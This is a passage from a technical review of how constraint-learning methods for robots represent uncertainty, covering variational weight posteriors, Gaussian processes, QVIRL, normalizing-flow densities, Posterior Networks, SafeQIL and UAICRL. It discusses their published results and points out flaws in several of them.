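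But these experiments don't measure the variance in a gap. They stay on one peak by design, and image accuracy depends mostly on inputs that resemble the training data. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof does not show that training will find the good posterior, and Foong and colleagues have evidence that it often does not. They divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the fitted one at 300 points along a line through both clusters. The fits were often ten times too narrow in the gap and somewhat too wide at the data, the same pattern as in the two-weight table. Adding layers did not help. When they started training from a q that already had the right bulge, maximising the bound removed it, so the objective is at least partly at fault.

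A later discussion in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) narrows the disagreement. The predictive uncertainty of a network with a factorised posterior and three layers of 100 units widened between clusters, though less than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Depth can recover some of the variance, but may not always do so.

Losing variance does practical harm when someone uses the variance to choose data. On a 14-dimensional data set about ship propulsion, Foong and colleagues started with five random points and let each method add the 50 points where its variance was highest. The table gives the test error, on a scale where always predicting zero scores about 1.

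| Method | Hidden layers | Points chosen by variance | Points chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process limit | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Factorised weights | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian-process limit | 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Factorised weights | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by variance was far worse than choosing them at random, because the factorised fit led it to skip clusters that lay between others. With four layers, it was almost no better than random. A robot that asked for demonstrations where this variance was highest would waste the expert's time.

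### Wide networks that revert to the prior

Factorised posteriors over the weights can also overstate variance. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with Gaussian observation noise and activation functions symmetric about the origin, such as tanh, the best factorised posterior reverts to the prior as the network widens. The variance is then too large everywhere, including at the data.

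The cause is the penalty on the approximation's divergence from the prior, which grows as the weights move. For one hidden layer of M units and inputs of typical size, the paper's bound limits the average output's movement from the prior to about 0.94/√M times the divergence. Moving the output by 1 therefore takes a divergence of at least 8.5 with 64 units and 85 with 6,400. For a given data set, the divergence that a better fit can justify has an upper limit that doesn't depend on M, so the possible movement shrinks toward zero as the layer widens. In the paper's experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the fitted average was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the layer had more than 1,000 units.

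Coker and colleagues say that their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width, and layers of 64 units, the size VICRL uses, are narrow. The theorem also fails for rectified linear units, as they show with a counterexample, though in their tests these networks also fitted the data worse as they widened. Practitioners often reduce the weight on the divergence to get a better fit. This improves accuracy, but the width of the posterior then depends partly on the chosen weight.

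### Gaussian processes widen by construction

A Gaussian process skips the weights and puts a distribution directly on functions, such that the values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at two points correlate, and the length scale sets how quickly that correlation fades with distance. After observations at points X with noise variance σ², the variance at a new point z is

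k(z,z) − k(z,X) [k(X,X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X,z).

With the common squared-exponential kernel, one noiseless observation and a length scale of 1, this reduces to 1 − exp(−d²) at distance d. The variance is 0.22 of the prior variance at distance 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Halfway between two observations four length scales apart, it is 0.96. Training cannot remove this rise in variance between observations unless it changes the kernel.

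An expert who takes a shortest path bends it only where something is in the way. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) use this to learn constraints in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. For each step, they solve a small optimisation problem that tests whether the path could be locally optimal without the unknown constraint. If it could not, the path touches the constraint boundary there, and they then calculate the direction in which the constraint increases. They train a Gaussian process on these boundary points and directions, and penalise it for marking demonstrated states as unsafe.

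The planner then computes the joint probability that all points of a candidate trajectory are safe, and keeps the trajectory if that probability is high enough. Because the joint probability accounts for correlations between points, this avoids the error of multiplying separate probabilities for each step.

Chou, Wang and Berenson also classified states directly, calling a state safe if the mean of the constraint function plus a margin was below zero. The table shows results with no margin and with a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, which corresponds to 99% confidence for a Gaussian. The last column shows results for an ordinary neural network trained on the same points.

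| Task | Wrongly called safe: no margin | With margin | Wrongly called unsafe: no margin | With margin | Wrongly called safe: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on hilly ground | 1.7% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 66% | 16% |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 3.2% | 0.14% | 1.6% | 87% | 11% |
| Quadrotor, tree | 0.6% | 0.00% | 0.7% | 38% | 23% |
| Three-joint arm | 1.4% | 0.003% | 0.7% | 73% | 15% |

The margin removes nearly all the dangerous errors by ruling out most of the map far from the demonstrations. Chou, Wang and Berenson call this caution potentially desirable but also list it as a limitation, since it may restrict the robot needlessly. Their evidence that the probabilities are right is weak. With a required safety probability of 0.9, all five car plans and all six tree plans were safe, but if each plan had exactly a 90% chance of being safe, all 11 would be safe 31% of the time.

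A Gaussian process also depends heavily on its length scale. If the true length scale is 1 and the fitted one is 2, the variance at distance 1 from the only observation is 0.22 of the prior instead of 0.63. In high dimensions, the variance can instead be too large. A state that differs from the only observation by a tenth of a length scale in each of the Ant benchmark's 113 quantities has 0.68 of the prior variance, so almost every state is treated as unfamiliar. Constraint learners avoid this by choosing a few relevant coordinates in advance, such as position, which requires knowing which ones matter.

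The variance does seem good enough for choosing demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, posted in December 2025, draws several plausible constraints from the Gaussian process, finds the most uncertain point on each one's boundary, and picks start and goal states that should make the expert pass close to it. For a simulated quadrotor, the learned constraint classified 99.2% of 27,000 sampled points correctly, against 94.2% with randomly chosen starts and goals. The opposite happened with one-layer factorised networks on the ship data. But the method also uses the shape of the sampled boundaries, so the variance may not explain all of the improvement, and accuracy doesn't measure calibration.

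### A variational posterior checked against samples

The most thorough check of a variational posterior learned from demonstrations concerns rewards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published their method, QVIRL, in August 2026. It puts the distribution on Q-values, where the Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Going from rewards to Q-values means solving a planning problem, but the way back is a single equation:

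R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max Q(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over its actions a′, and γ discounts later rewards. QVIRL therefore never has to plan during training. It also models correlations between Q-values explicitly, which a factorised q would lose. The maximum of several Gaussians is not Gaussian, so the method approximates it with one that has roughly the same mean and variance.

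Bajgar and colleagues drew 5,000 samples as a reference posterior, using the method from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used 100 random eight-by-eight grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps, so the expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states. They also tested AVRIL, the variational method from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, after tuning it on separate grids.

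| Measure | Sampled reference | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average distance from the sampled reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

Coverage alone is a weak test here. The true rewards came from the prior distribution, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also cover about 90%. The distance in the last row shows that QVIRL does not do this, at least on average.

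AVRIL's posterior can collapse because it ties the rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values, which leaves out the uncertainty about which policy is best. On a three-by-three grid, its standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the samples had standard deviations of 40 to 64. The result depended on the strength of this tie. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 brought the standard deviation below 0.001 in eight states, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

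Bajgar and colleagues also built a small grid to isolate the undemonstrated case. The learner knows every reward except that of one tile, for which its prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 10. It sees one demonstration, which is consistent with the tile being either worth crossing or worth avoiding. QVIRL's posterior for the tile closely matched the sampled one. With the posterior mean, the value from the corner below the tile was 8.0 for the shortcut across it and 5.2 for the detour, so the policy took the shortcut. With the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7 and the policy took the detour. A constraint learner should also avoid a place that the expert avoided for unclear reasons, which requires an accurate standard deviation.

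The tails are less accurate than the averages. Bajgar and colleagues also trained cautious policies to maximise the average return over the worst 10% of sampled rewards. With the sampled posterior, this training raised that return from 59.9 to 62.1, where 100 is optimal. With QVIRL's posterior, the return went from 49.0 to 49.7, a change within the margin of error. The coverage figures also pool visited and unvisited states, so they could hide a difference between them.

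The checks also cover only the grids, where QVIRL fits a joint Gaussian over a table of values and computes the divergence from the prior over all states. Bajgar and colleagues had no sampled reference for the larger, continuous tasks. In those tasks, QVIRL uses a neural network and computes the divergence only on batches of data, with a weight that the user must set. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states that the expert did not visit, because the data inform the posterior only at the states they include.

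### What a check on a neural constraint would take

None of the methods discussed so far pairs a distribution over the weights of a neural constraint with a sampled reference posterior. Foong and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues sampled weights, but for regression and classification, where each data point has a label. QVIRL's reference posterior is over rewards. Papadimitriou and colleagues sampled posteriors over constraints, but without a network.

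For constraints in continuous spaces, *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) comes closest to providing a usable reference posterior. It assumes that the unsafe region is a union of boxes and finds every set of box parameters that makes the demonstrations locally optimal. The posterior is the prior restricted to those parameters and rescaled. It is exact if the box assumption holds, and box edges that the demonstrations don't constrain stay as uncertain as they were under the prior. One could fit a cost network's weight posterior to the same demonstrations and compare the two posteriors at places the expert never went.

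A small grid would allow a stricter test, with the same network and prior on both sides of the comparison. Farquhar and colleagues used over 2.5 million network evaluations for each depth they studied. In a robot simulator, each evaluation would need a new policy. On a ten-by-ten grid with five actions and 50 steps, computing Z(φ) takes about 25,000 table updates, so 2.5 million evaluations would take about 60 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

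## What can a normalizing flow fitted to demonstrations say about safety?

Besides serving as posteriors over network weights, normalizing flows can model states and actions directly. Two constraint-learning methods use them this way to compute an exact probability density for any state-action pair. A low density means that such pairs are rare in the training data. How well low density indicates danger depends on what the density measures and how it behaves away from the data.

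### How a flow computes a density

A flow passes a data point x through an invertible function f, which training adjusts until the outputs z = f(x) look like draws from a standard Gaussian. In one dimension the density of x is

p(x) = g(f(x)) × |f′(x)|,

where g is the Gaussian density. The derivative f′ accounts for stretching. If f spreads one metre of x over a wide range of z, that metre receives more of the Gaussian's probability.

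Suppose drivers usually keep a gap of about 30 m to the car in front, and the flow has learned f(x) = ln(x/30)/0.2.

| Gap x | z = f(x) | Gaussian density at z | f′(x) | Density of x, per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | −3.47 | 0.00098 | 0.333 | 0.00033 |
| 30 m | 0 | 0.40 | 0.167 | 0.066 |
| 60 m | 3.47 | 0.00098 | 0.083 | 0.00008 |

Gaps of 15 m and 60 m are equally far from the centre in z, but the 15 m gap has four times the density. The benchmark's highway distance task requires a gap of at least 20 m, so the gap with the higher density is forbidden.

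With several quantities, the derivative becomes the determinant of a matrix of partial derivatives, which is slow to compute for a general function. A masked autoregressive flow avoids this by treating the quantities in order. For each xᵢ, a network computes a mean μᵢ and a log-scale αᵢ from the earlier quantities only, and the flow sets zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/exp(αᵢ). For example, if speed comes first and the gap second, a 30 m gap can be ordinary at 15 m/s and improbable at 30 m/s. Because each zᵢ depends only on xᵢ and the earlier quantities, the matrix is triangular, and the logarithm of its determinant is −Σαᵢ. The network computes every μᵢ and αᵢ in one pass, with a mask that removes connections from later quantities. Stacking several such layers lets the flow fit distributions with more complicated shapes. RealNVP, another common flow, splits the quantities into two groups and shifts and scales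 one group by amounts computed from the other.

### A flow that chooses which trajectories to penalise

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn a soft constraint, which the expert satisfies on average over trajectories but may break in any single one. Their method alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to collect reward while keeping its expected cost under a budget β, and adds that policy to a growing collection. It then adjusts the cost network c to minimise

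−J_mix(c) + λ max(0, J_E(c) − β),

where J_mix is the expected cost of the collected policies and J_E that of the expert. The cost of the learner's behaviour rises, and a penalty with λ = 15 applies whenever the expert's cost exceeds the budget.

As in other ICRL methods, the two terms conflict where the learner behaves like the expert, and the flow reduces this conflict. Before the loop starts, Gaurav and colleagues fit a RealNVP flow to the expert's state-action pairs and compute the mean and standard deviation of −log p over those pairs. They count a step in a learner trajectory as unusual if its −log p is more than one standard deviation above the mean. A trajectory's weight w(τ) is its fraction of unusual steps. The method samples the collected policies in proportion to their average weight and multiplies each sampled trajectory's cost by w(τ) when computing J_mix. A trajectory with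 30 unusual steps out of 100 therefore counts ten times as much as one with 3 out of 100.

The flow never enters the cost or the policy's objective, and the cost network remains a point estimate. For Gaussian data in two dimensions, the flow's threshold would count about 14% of the expert's own steps as unusual, so a perfect imitator would still have a weight of about 0.14. The paper's text describes a check on whether −log p lies within one standard deviation of the mean, which would also flag steps of unusually high density. The printed algorithm flags only low density, and this difference matters for robots.

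Gaurav and colleagues measured the squared error between the learned and true costs on an evenly spaced grid. This tests the learned cost more directly than the benchmark's violation rates do, because the grid includes places that no policy visited. The table gives averages over five seeds. The 2021 method is the point-estimate ICRL of Anwar and colleagues, and GAIL-Constraint adds a penalty from an imitation learner's classifier to the reward.

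| Task | Flow-weighted method | 2021 ICRL | GAIL-Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| CartPole, stay in the middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Ant | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

About 40% of the Ant grid is forbidden, so a network that classified everything as allowed would score 0.40, almost the same as the 2021 method. On Half-Cheetah, the 2021 method's policy visited states closer to the expert's than the flow-weighted method's policy did (a distance of 7.5 against 10.2), although the 2021 method's constraint was far worse. Gaurav and colleagues say that the 2021 method may have needed more tuning, and they did search over budgets for their own method.

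The flow contributes little to the method's performance. Using the collection of policies without the flow's weights, the method converged more slowly on Grid B and the middle CartPole task, and about equally fast on the other CartPole task. Gaurav and colleagues call the improvement from reweighting minor.

Gaurav and colleagues also used two sets of real driving data, for which nobody knows the true constraint. The method learned from about 100 HighD trajectories to require a gap of 60 to 80 m at 20 m/s and 125 to 150 m at 40 m/s. The baselines required 160 to 180 m at the higher speed and assigned high cost to more of the states that drivers had been in. From about 1,000 lane changes in ExiD, a similar data set, the method learned a high cost for moving sideways away from the target lane. Gaurav and colleagues interpret this movement as relatively unsafe. But a driver who wants to reach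 the left lane has no reason to steer right, whether or not that is dangerous.

### A flow that separates two kinds of expert

Trucks and cars keep different distances, so a single constraint fitted to both will be wrong for at least one of them. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, use a masked autoregressive flow to sort unlabelled demonstrations by type of expert. Their method, MMICRL, gives the flow, the policy and the constraint network an extra input k, the type, and repeats four steps:

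1. It generates trajectories with the policy for a randomly chosen k, and trains the flow to give those trajectories high density under that k.
2. It assigns each expert trajectory to the type under which the sum of log p(s,a | k) over its steps is largest.
3. It updates each type's constraint with the usual expert and nominal terms, using only that type's trajectories.
4. It trains the policies to collect reward within their constraints, with a bonus for resembling typical steps of their own type more than those of other types.

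The flow thus learns from the learner's trajectories, which have known types, and only afterwards scores the expert's.

Whole trajectories are much easier to sort by type than single steps. If each of 100 steps is 5% more probable under one type, the product favours that type by 131 to 1. These odds are overstated because the calculation treats steps as independent, when neighbouring steps are nearly identical. If the trajectory contained only ten steps' worth of separate information, the odds would be 1.6 to 1. The only posterior probability the flow provides is for which type produced a trajectory.

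Qiao and colleagues tested MMICRL on four robots, using three seeds. Each robot had two types of expert with opposite constraints. For example, one type was blocked from x ≤ −3 and the other from x ≥ 3. The table compares MMICRL's violation rates for each type with those of MECL with a single shared constraint and a variant that uses a classifier to identify types from single steps.

| Task | MMICRL | One shared constraint | Single-step classifier |
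|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% / 0% | 100% / 50% | 25% / 93% |
| Ant | 0% / 0% | 0% / 67% | 34% / 37% |
| Swimmer | 55% / 28% | 79% / 100% | 73% / 100% |
| Walker | 31% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% |

A shared constraint fails, as expected, because no single rule suits both types. On Ant, MMICRL also earned rewards of about 21,000 for each type, against 18,000 and 3,300 for the shared constraint. When Qiao and colleagues replaced the bonus in step 4 with the flow's log-probability of the right type, the violation rate on Half-Cheetah rose from zero to about a third for both types.

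Mistakes in sorting the expert trajectories do not seem to persist. Qiao and colleagues gave 20% of them wrong labels in the first round, and MMICRL still recovered the separate constraints. But the robots in that test run in opposite directions, which makes them easy to tell apart. A preliminary highway test was harder, with one type of car keeping a distance of at least 20 m and the other at least 40 m. The learned policies stayed above 20 m for the first type and mostly above 40 m for the second.

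### Rarely visited places can be dangerous or merely dull

A flow's density can't replace a posterior over constraints, because training the flow on demonstrations doesn't use the reward. In the three-route example, a flow fitted to the expert's trajectories gives both avoided routes a density near zero, but under the exact posterior only the tempting one is almost certainly forbidden.

High density can also mislead if the constraint is soft. In Gaurav and colleagues' CartPole tasks, the cart can start in the forbidden region, and the budget allows the expert to cross it. The flow then assigns high density to these forbidden states.

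Densities also depend on which variable the flow is fitted to. In the driving example, a 15 m gap has four times the density of a 60 m gap. If the flow is fitted to the logarithm of the gap instead, the two densities are equal, and if it is fitted to 1/gap, the 60 m gap has four times the density of the 15 m gap. Whether a gap is allowed does not depend on the choice of variable.

### Higher density for images the flow never saw

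Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a flow can be badly wrong even about where the data are. They trained Glow, a flow for images, on one collection of pictures and computed the density it assigned to another. They reported bits per dimension, for which a lower number means a higher density.

| Trained on | Held-out images of the same kind | Foreign images |
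|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a difference of 1.07 bits per dimension means that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives a typical house-number image about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. It gives images of a single colour the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. A flow trained on house numbers, however, gives CIFAR-10 images lower density than house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem as the flow trained on CIFAR-10, and averaging five separately trained flows changed almost nothing.

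The problem remained when Nalisnick and colleagues used flows whose stretching is the same for every input. The stretching term had looked responsible because the Gaussian part of the density was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be. For the constant-stretching flows, they derived an approximate explanation. House numbers and the training images have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the training data, where the density is high. Greying the images shrinks their variation and raises their density further.

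*Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook, explains the failure through typicality. In many dimensions, draws from a Gaussian almost never land near its peak, so a point from outside the distribution that lies near the peak has a higher density than a typical draw. The textbook adds that the failure occurs when such points lie near the centre in the low-variance directions, which dominate the density.

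Charpentier and colleagues, discussed below, cite *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) for the finding that detection improves with low-dimensional features learned for classification. Work on the image problem continues, for instance in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

### Does it happen with robot states?

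Robot states have far fewer dimensions than images and look more like rows of a table. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tests a plain density threshold on tabular data and rarely finds foreign data with higher density than the training data. It also cites a 2020 analysis of two tabular data sets, in which foreign data had lower density on average but overlapped heavily with the training data.

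This is encouraging, but an anomaly in tabular data may differ from normal rows in many columns, whereas a robot just past a forbidden line may be off in only one quantity. As a simple model of that case, suppose the expert's d observed quantities are independent Gaussians and a flow has fitted them perfectly. The table considers a state in which one quantity, such as position, is four standard deviations from its mean. It gives how far the state's −log p is above the expert's average, in standard deviations of the expert's −log p. A positive number means that the state looks unusual.

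| Observed quantities d | Other quantities vary as usual | Other quantities all at their means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 18 (Half-Cheetah) | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| 76 (highway) | 1.2 | −4.9 |
| 113 (Ant) | 1.0 | −6.5 |

In the middle column, the violation becomes harder to distinguish from variation in the other quantities as d grows. On Ant, it is right at Gaurav and colleagues' threshold, which about one in six of the expert's own steps would also cross. In the last column, the forbidden state is more probable under the flow than an average expert state when there are 18 quantities or more. A robot that stops beyond the line could produce a similar result, since joint velocities of zero are near the average for legs that swing back and forth. The one-sided rule in the printed algorithm would treat such a state as expert-like. The two-sided check in the text would catch it for the highway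 and Ant, but not for Half-Cheetah.

Real robot quantities are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller and the true figures are probably milder. But correlation also creates low-variance directions. If the expert's torso height has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a harmless wobble of 5 cm lowers log p by 12.5. If its position has a standard deviation of 2 m, going 5 m out of bounds lowers log p by only 3.1.

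Both problems largely disappear if someone picks the few quantities that matter in advance, as with Gaussian processes. Gaurav and colleagues did this for their constraint network, which had one or two inputs per task, such as the robot's position or a car's speed and gap.

### Turning density into evidence counts

VICRL's Beta distributions have no reason to widen away from the data. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, designed a classifier that does this by construction. An encoder network maps an input to a short vector z, and a separate flow for each class c models the density of z among that class's training examples. The Dirichlet parameter for the class is

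α_c = 1 + N_c × p(z | c),

where N_c is the number of training examples in the class. Since a density integrates to 1, the added evidence integrates to N_c over the whole space of z. High evidence in one place forces low evidence elsewhere, and far from all the data every α_c returns to 1, the flat prior.

The limit on total evidence matters because the training loss is an evidence lower bound with a weight of 0.00001 on the entropy term. By Shen and colleagues' formula, an unrestricted network trained with that loss would assign every point evidence equivalent to 100,000 observations.

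Charpentier and colleagues tested the method on a table with 49 measurements per row, leaving two of the 11 classes out of training. The method scored 88.7 out of 100 at recognising the missing classes as unfamiliar, against 50.6 for an ensemble and 40.6 for dropout. Without the flow, its score fell to 31.2. On the image pair where Glow failed, it scored 77.7, against 53.6 for dropout. Modelling short learned vectors instead of raw pixels evidently helped.

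To apply this to feasibility, suppose an expert supplies 1,000 state-action pairs, all labelled "allowed", and the pairs follow a standard Gaussian in a two-dimensional z. The density at distance r from the centre is 0.159 × exp(−r²/2), so the feasibility there follows Beta(1 + 159 exp(−r²/2), 1).

| Distance from the centre | Evidence for "allowed" | Mean feasibility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
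| 0 | 159 | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The distribution over costs is narrow where the expert went and widens to the prior elsewhere. Ten times as many demonstrations would give ten times the evidence at each point, whereas VICRL's objective does not scale the evidence with the number of demonstrations.

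But the example assumes a good encoder. When every label is "allowed", the loss does not train the encoder to keep demonstrated and undemonstrated states apart. If the encoder maps a state behind the forbidden line to the centre, that state also gets Beta(160, 1). Skipping the encoder does not work in high dimensions. For 18 standard Gaussian quantities, 1,000 pairs contribute less than 0.0001 units of evidence even at the peak density, so the distribution would be flat everywhere. Charpentier and colleagues also found that too many dimensions in z hurt performance. The evidence depends on the scale of z too, and shrinking both dimensions tenfold multiplies it by 100.

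The method also gets no evidence that any behaviour is forbidden. Its feasibility estimate returns to 0.5 on both avoided routes of the three-route example, which is about right for the unattractive route and badly wrong for the tempting one. Treating the learner's trajectories as forbidden examples would supply the missing evidence, but it would also penalise good imitation. If the learner also supplied 1,000 pairs with the same distribution as the expert's, the posterior at the centre would be Beta(160, 160), which assigns a feasibility of 0.5 to the expert's most common behaviour with high confidence.

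Posterior Networks may still be untried in constraint learning. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 18 key methods or groups of methods up to 2024 and describes none of them as a Posterior Network.

### Lowering values outside the demonstrations

If unfamiliar places are to be treated with suspicion anyway, a learner can do so without a posterior. SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros published in February 2026, works on Q-values. A classifier estimates the probability D(s) that state s came from the demonstrations rather than from the learner. Where D(s) is high, the Q-value learns from the task reward. Where it is low, the method adds two corrections:

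- The Q-value learns from a penalty, log D(s), instead of the task reward. The penalty is −0.7 at D = 0.5 and −4.6 at D = 0.01.
- The method looks up the most similar demonstrated state and estimates the value of continuing as the expert did from there. If the learner's Q-value is higher, the loss grows with the square of the excess, weighted by 1 − D(s).

For example, if D(s) = 0.25, the learner's Q-value is 20 and the demonstrated value is 8, the second correction adds 0.75 × 12² = 108 to the loss. If the Q-value is 5, it adds nothing. The limit is meant to stop a large reward from leading the policy through states whose safety is doubtful.

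Similarity here means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two state vectors and ignores their lengths, so s and 2s count as identical. (The printed formula selects the least similar state, presumably by mistake.) The classifier's outputs also don't have to integrate to one, as a flow's density does. D(s) can therefore take any value in regions that neither the expert nor the learner has visited, whereas a flow's density has to be low over most of the space.

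In the Safety-Gymnasium tests, SafeQIL had a clearly lower cost than VICRL only on Point Goal, where its cost was 34 and it earned less than half the human's reward. VICRL was safer on Point Circle and Car Button, where SafeQIL's costs were 29 and 70, and the two had about the same cost on Car Push. Both methods failed the car tasks, though SafeQIL, whose rewards were slightly negative, failed less badly.

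The ablation is weak evidence for limiting Q-values. Without the limit, the average cost on Point Goal fell from 34 to 29, while the standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 14. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that the limit makes safety more consistent, but three seeds are few for estimating a standard deviation.

SafeQIL is not designed to distinguish dangerous states from uninteresting ones. Its Q-values also combine reward and safety, so it produces no separate constraint that could be transferred to a new task.

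## Does training on generated trajectories reduce uncertainty about the constraint?

More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, but expert demonstrations are hard to collect. In Uncertainty-Aware ICRL (UAICRL), Xu and Liu train a model to generate extra trajectories and add them to the training set. They also change the policy learner so that it guards against bad outcomes caused by randomness in the environment. In their survey, Liu and colleagues present the generated data as an alternative to modelling the posterior, and say it reduces uncertainty about the constraint network's parameters. It can do so only if the new trajectories contain information about the constraint that the demonstrations lack.

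### Disagreement between dropout draws

UAICRL measures epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the network's weights and the feasibility of an unfamiliar trajectory, which is how much the true label would reveal about the weights. Xu and Liu estimate it with dropout. They run the constraint network M times with different units switched off, which gives M feasibilities p₁, …, p_M, and compute

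I ≈ H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The entropy H measures how undecided a yes-or-no prediction is. It is zero at p = 0 or 1 and highest at p = 0.5, where it equals log 2 = 0.693 nats (using natural logarithms). If two draws give 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.5, with entropy 0.693. Each draw has entropy 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. This estimate has the known limits of dropout: the spread across draws need not shrink with more data or widen between demonstrated regions.

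To make training lower the mutual information, Xu and Liu subtract α times its value from the log-likelihood. They then drop the entropy of the average prediction, arguing that it does not depend on the weights. This leaves a bonus of α times the average entropy of the individual draws' predictions, which rewards draws whose own predictions are uncertain.

| Feasibility in the two draws | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of a draw | Mutual information |
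|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Evidence that the trajectory is allowed would move the draws from the top row towards the bottom one. The bonus instead favours the second row. If both draws move to 0.5, the mutual information falls to zero, but the total uncertainty stays at its maximum and the model has learned nothing about the trajectory.

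The estimated average prediction depends on the weights because it is the mean of the same draws. Keeping the dropped entropy term would remove the pull from 0.9 towards 0.5 when the draws already agree. But the penalty on disagreement would still make the draws agree whether or not any data support the agreement, so they would collapse in places without demonstrations.

The printed objective also applies the entropy to the feasibility of a whole trajectory. This feasibility is a product over the steps, so it is usually close to zero for an unfamiliar trajectory. The entropy bonus raises it and could remove false constraints without any generated data. The printed algorithm does not specify which unfamiliar trajectories to use, and the list of hyperparameters omits both α and the dropout rate. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to look for these details in Jasonxu1225's code.

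### A generator built from flows

Xu and Liu argue that the entropy they dropped falls to zero once the data set contains the trajectory and its label. They therefore generate labelled trajectories with a generative flow network, which is unrelated to a normalizing flow.

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced generative flow networks for problems like drug discovery, where chemists want a varied batch of promising molecules to test. A generative flow network builds an object step by step and produces each finished object x with probability proportional to a positive reward R(x), whereas a reinforcement learner tends to settle on the highest-scoring object.

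It assigns a flow F(s,a) to every action a in every state s, like water in a system of pipes. For every state s′ after the start, the flow in must equal the reward plus the flow out:

Σ F(s,a) = R(s′) + Σ F(s′,a′).

The sum on the left covers all state-action pairs that lead to s′, and the sum on the right covers all actions available in s′. Only end states have a reward. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the condition holds everywhere and the agent chooses each action with probability F(s,a) divided by the total flow through s, it finishes in end state x with probability R(x)/ΣR.

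For example, suppose an agent can step left or right. The left branch leads only to end state X, the right branch leads to X or Y, and both end states have reward 1. One solution sends 0.5 units of flow left and 1.5 right, with 0.5 of the right-hand flow going to X and 1 to Y. The agent then goes left a quarter of the time and reaches X and Y equally often. Another solution sends 1 unit left and 1 right, with all of the right-hand flow going to Y. The agent then goes left half the time but still reaches X and Y equally often. The condition determines how often the agent reaches each end state but not which route it takes.

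Robots have too many states and actions to sum over. *CFlowNets* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sums with averages over randomly sampled actions, and Xu and Liu adopt this version. The flow into a state depends on where the agent could have come from, so a "retrieval" network predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the flow-matching equation, because flows near the start of a trajectory are much larger than those near the end.

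Li and colleagues assume that no trajectory visits a state twice and that exactly one action leads from a given state to the next. Xu and Liu's robot experiments add random noise to every transition, so one action can lead to many next states and the retrieval network can at best predict a typical predecessor. Xu and Liu also list only 50 sampled flows, which in the Ant robot's eight action dimensions is about as sparse as a grid with fewer than two points per dimension.

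### Where the labels come from

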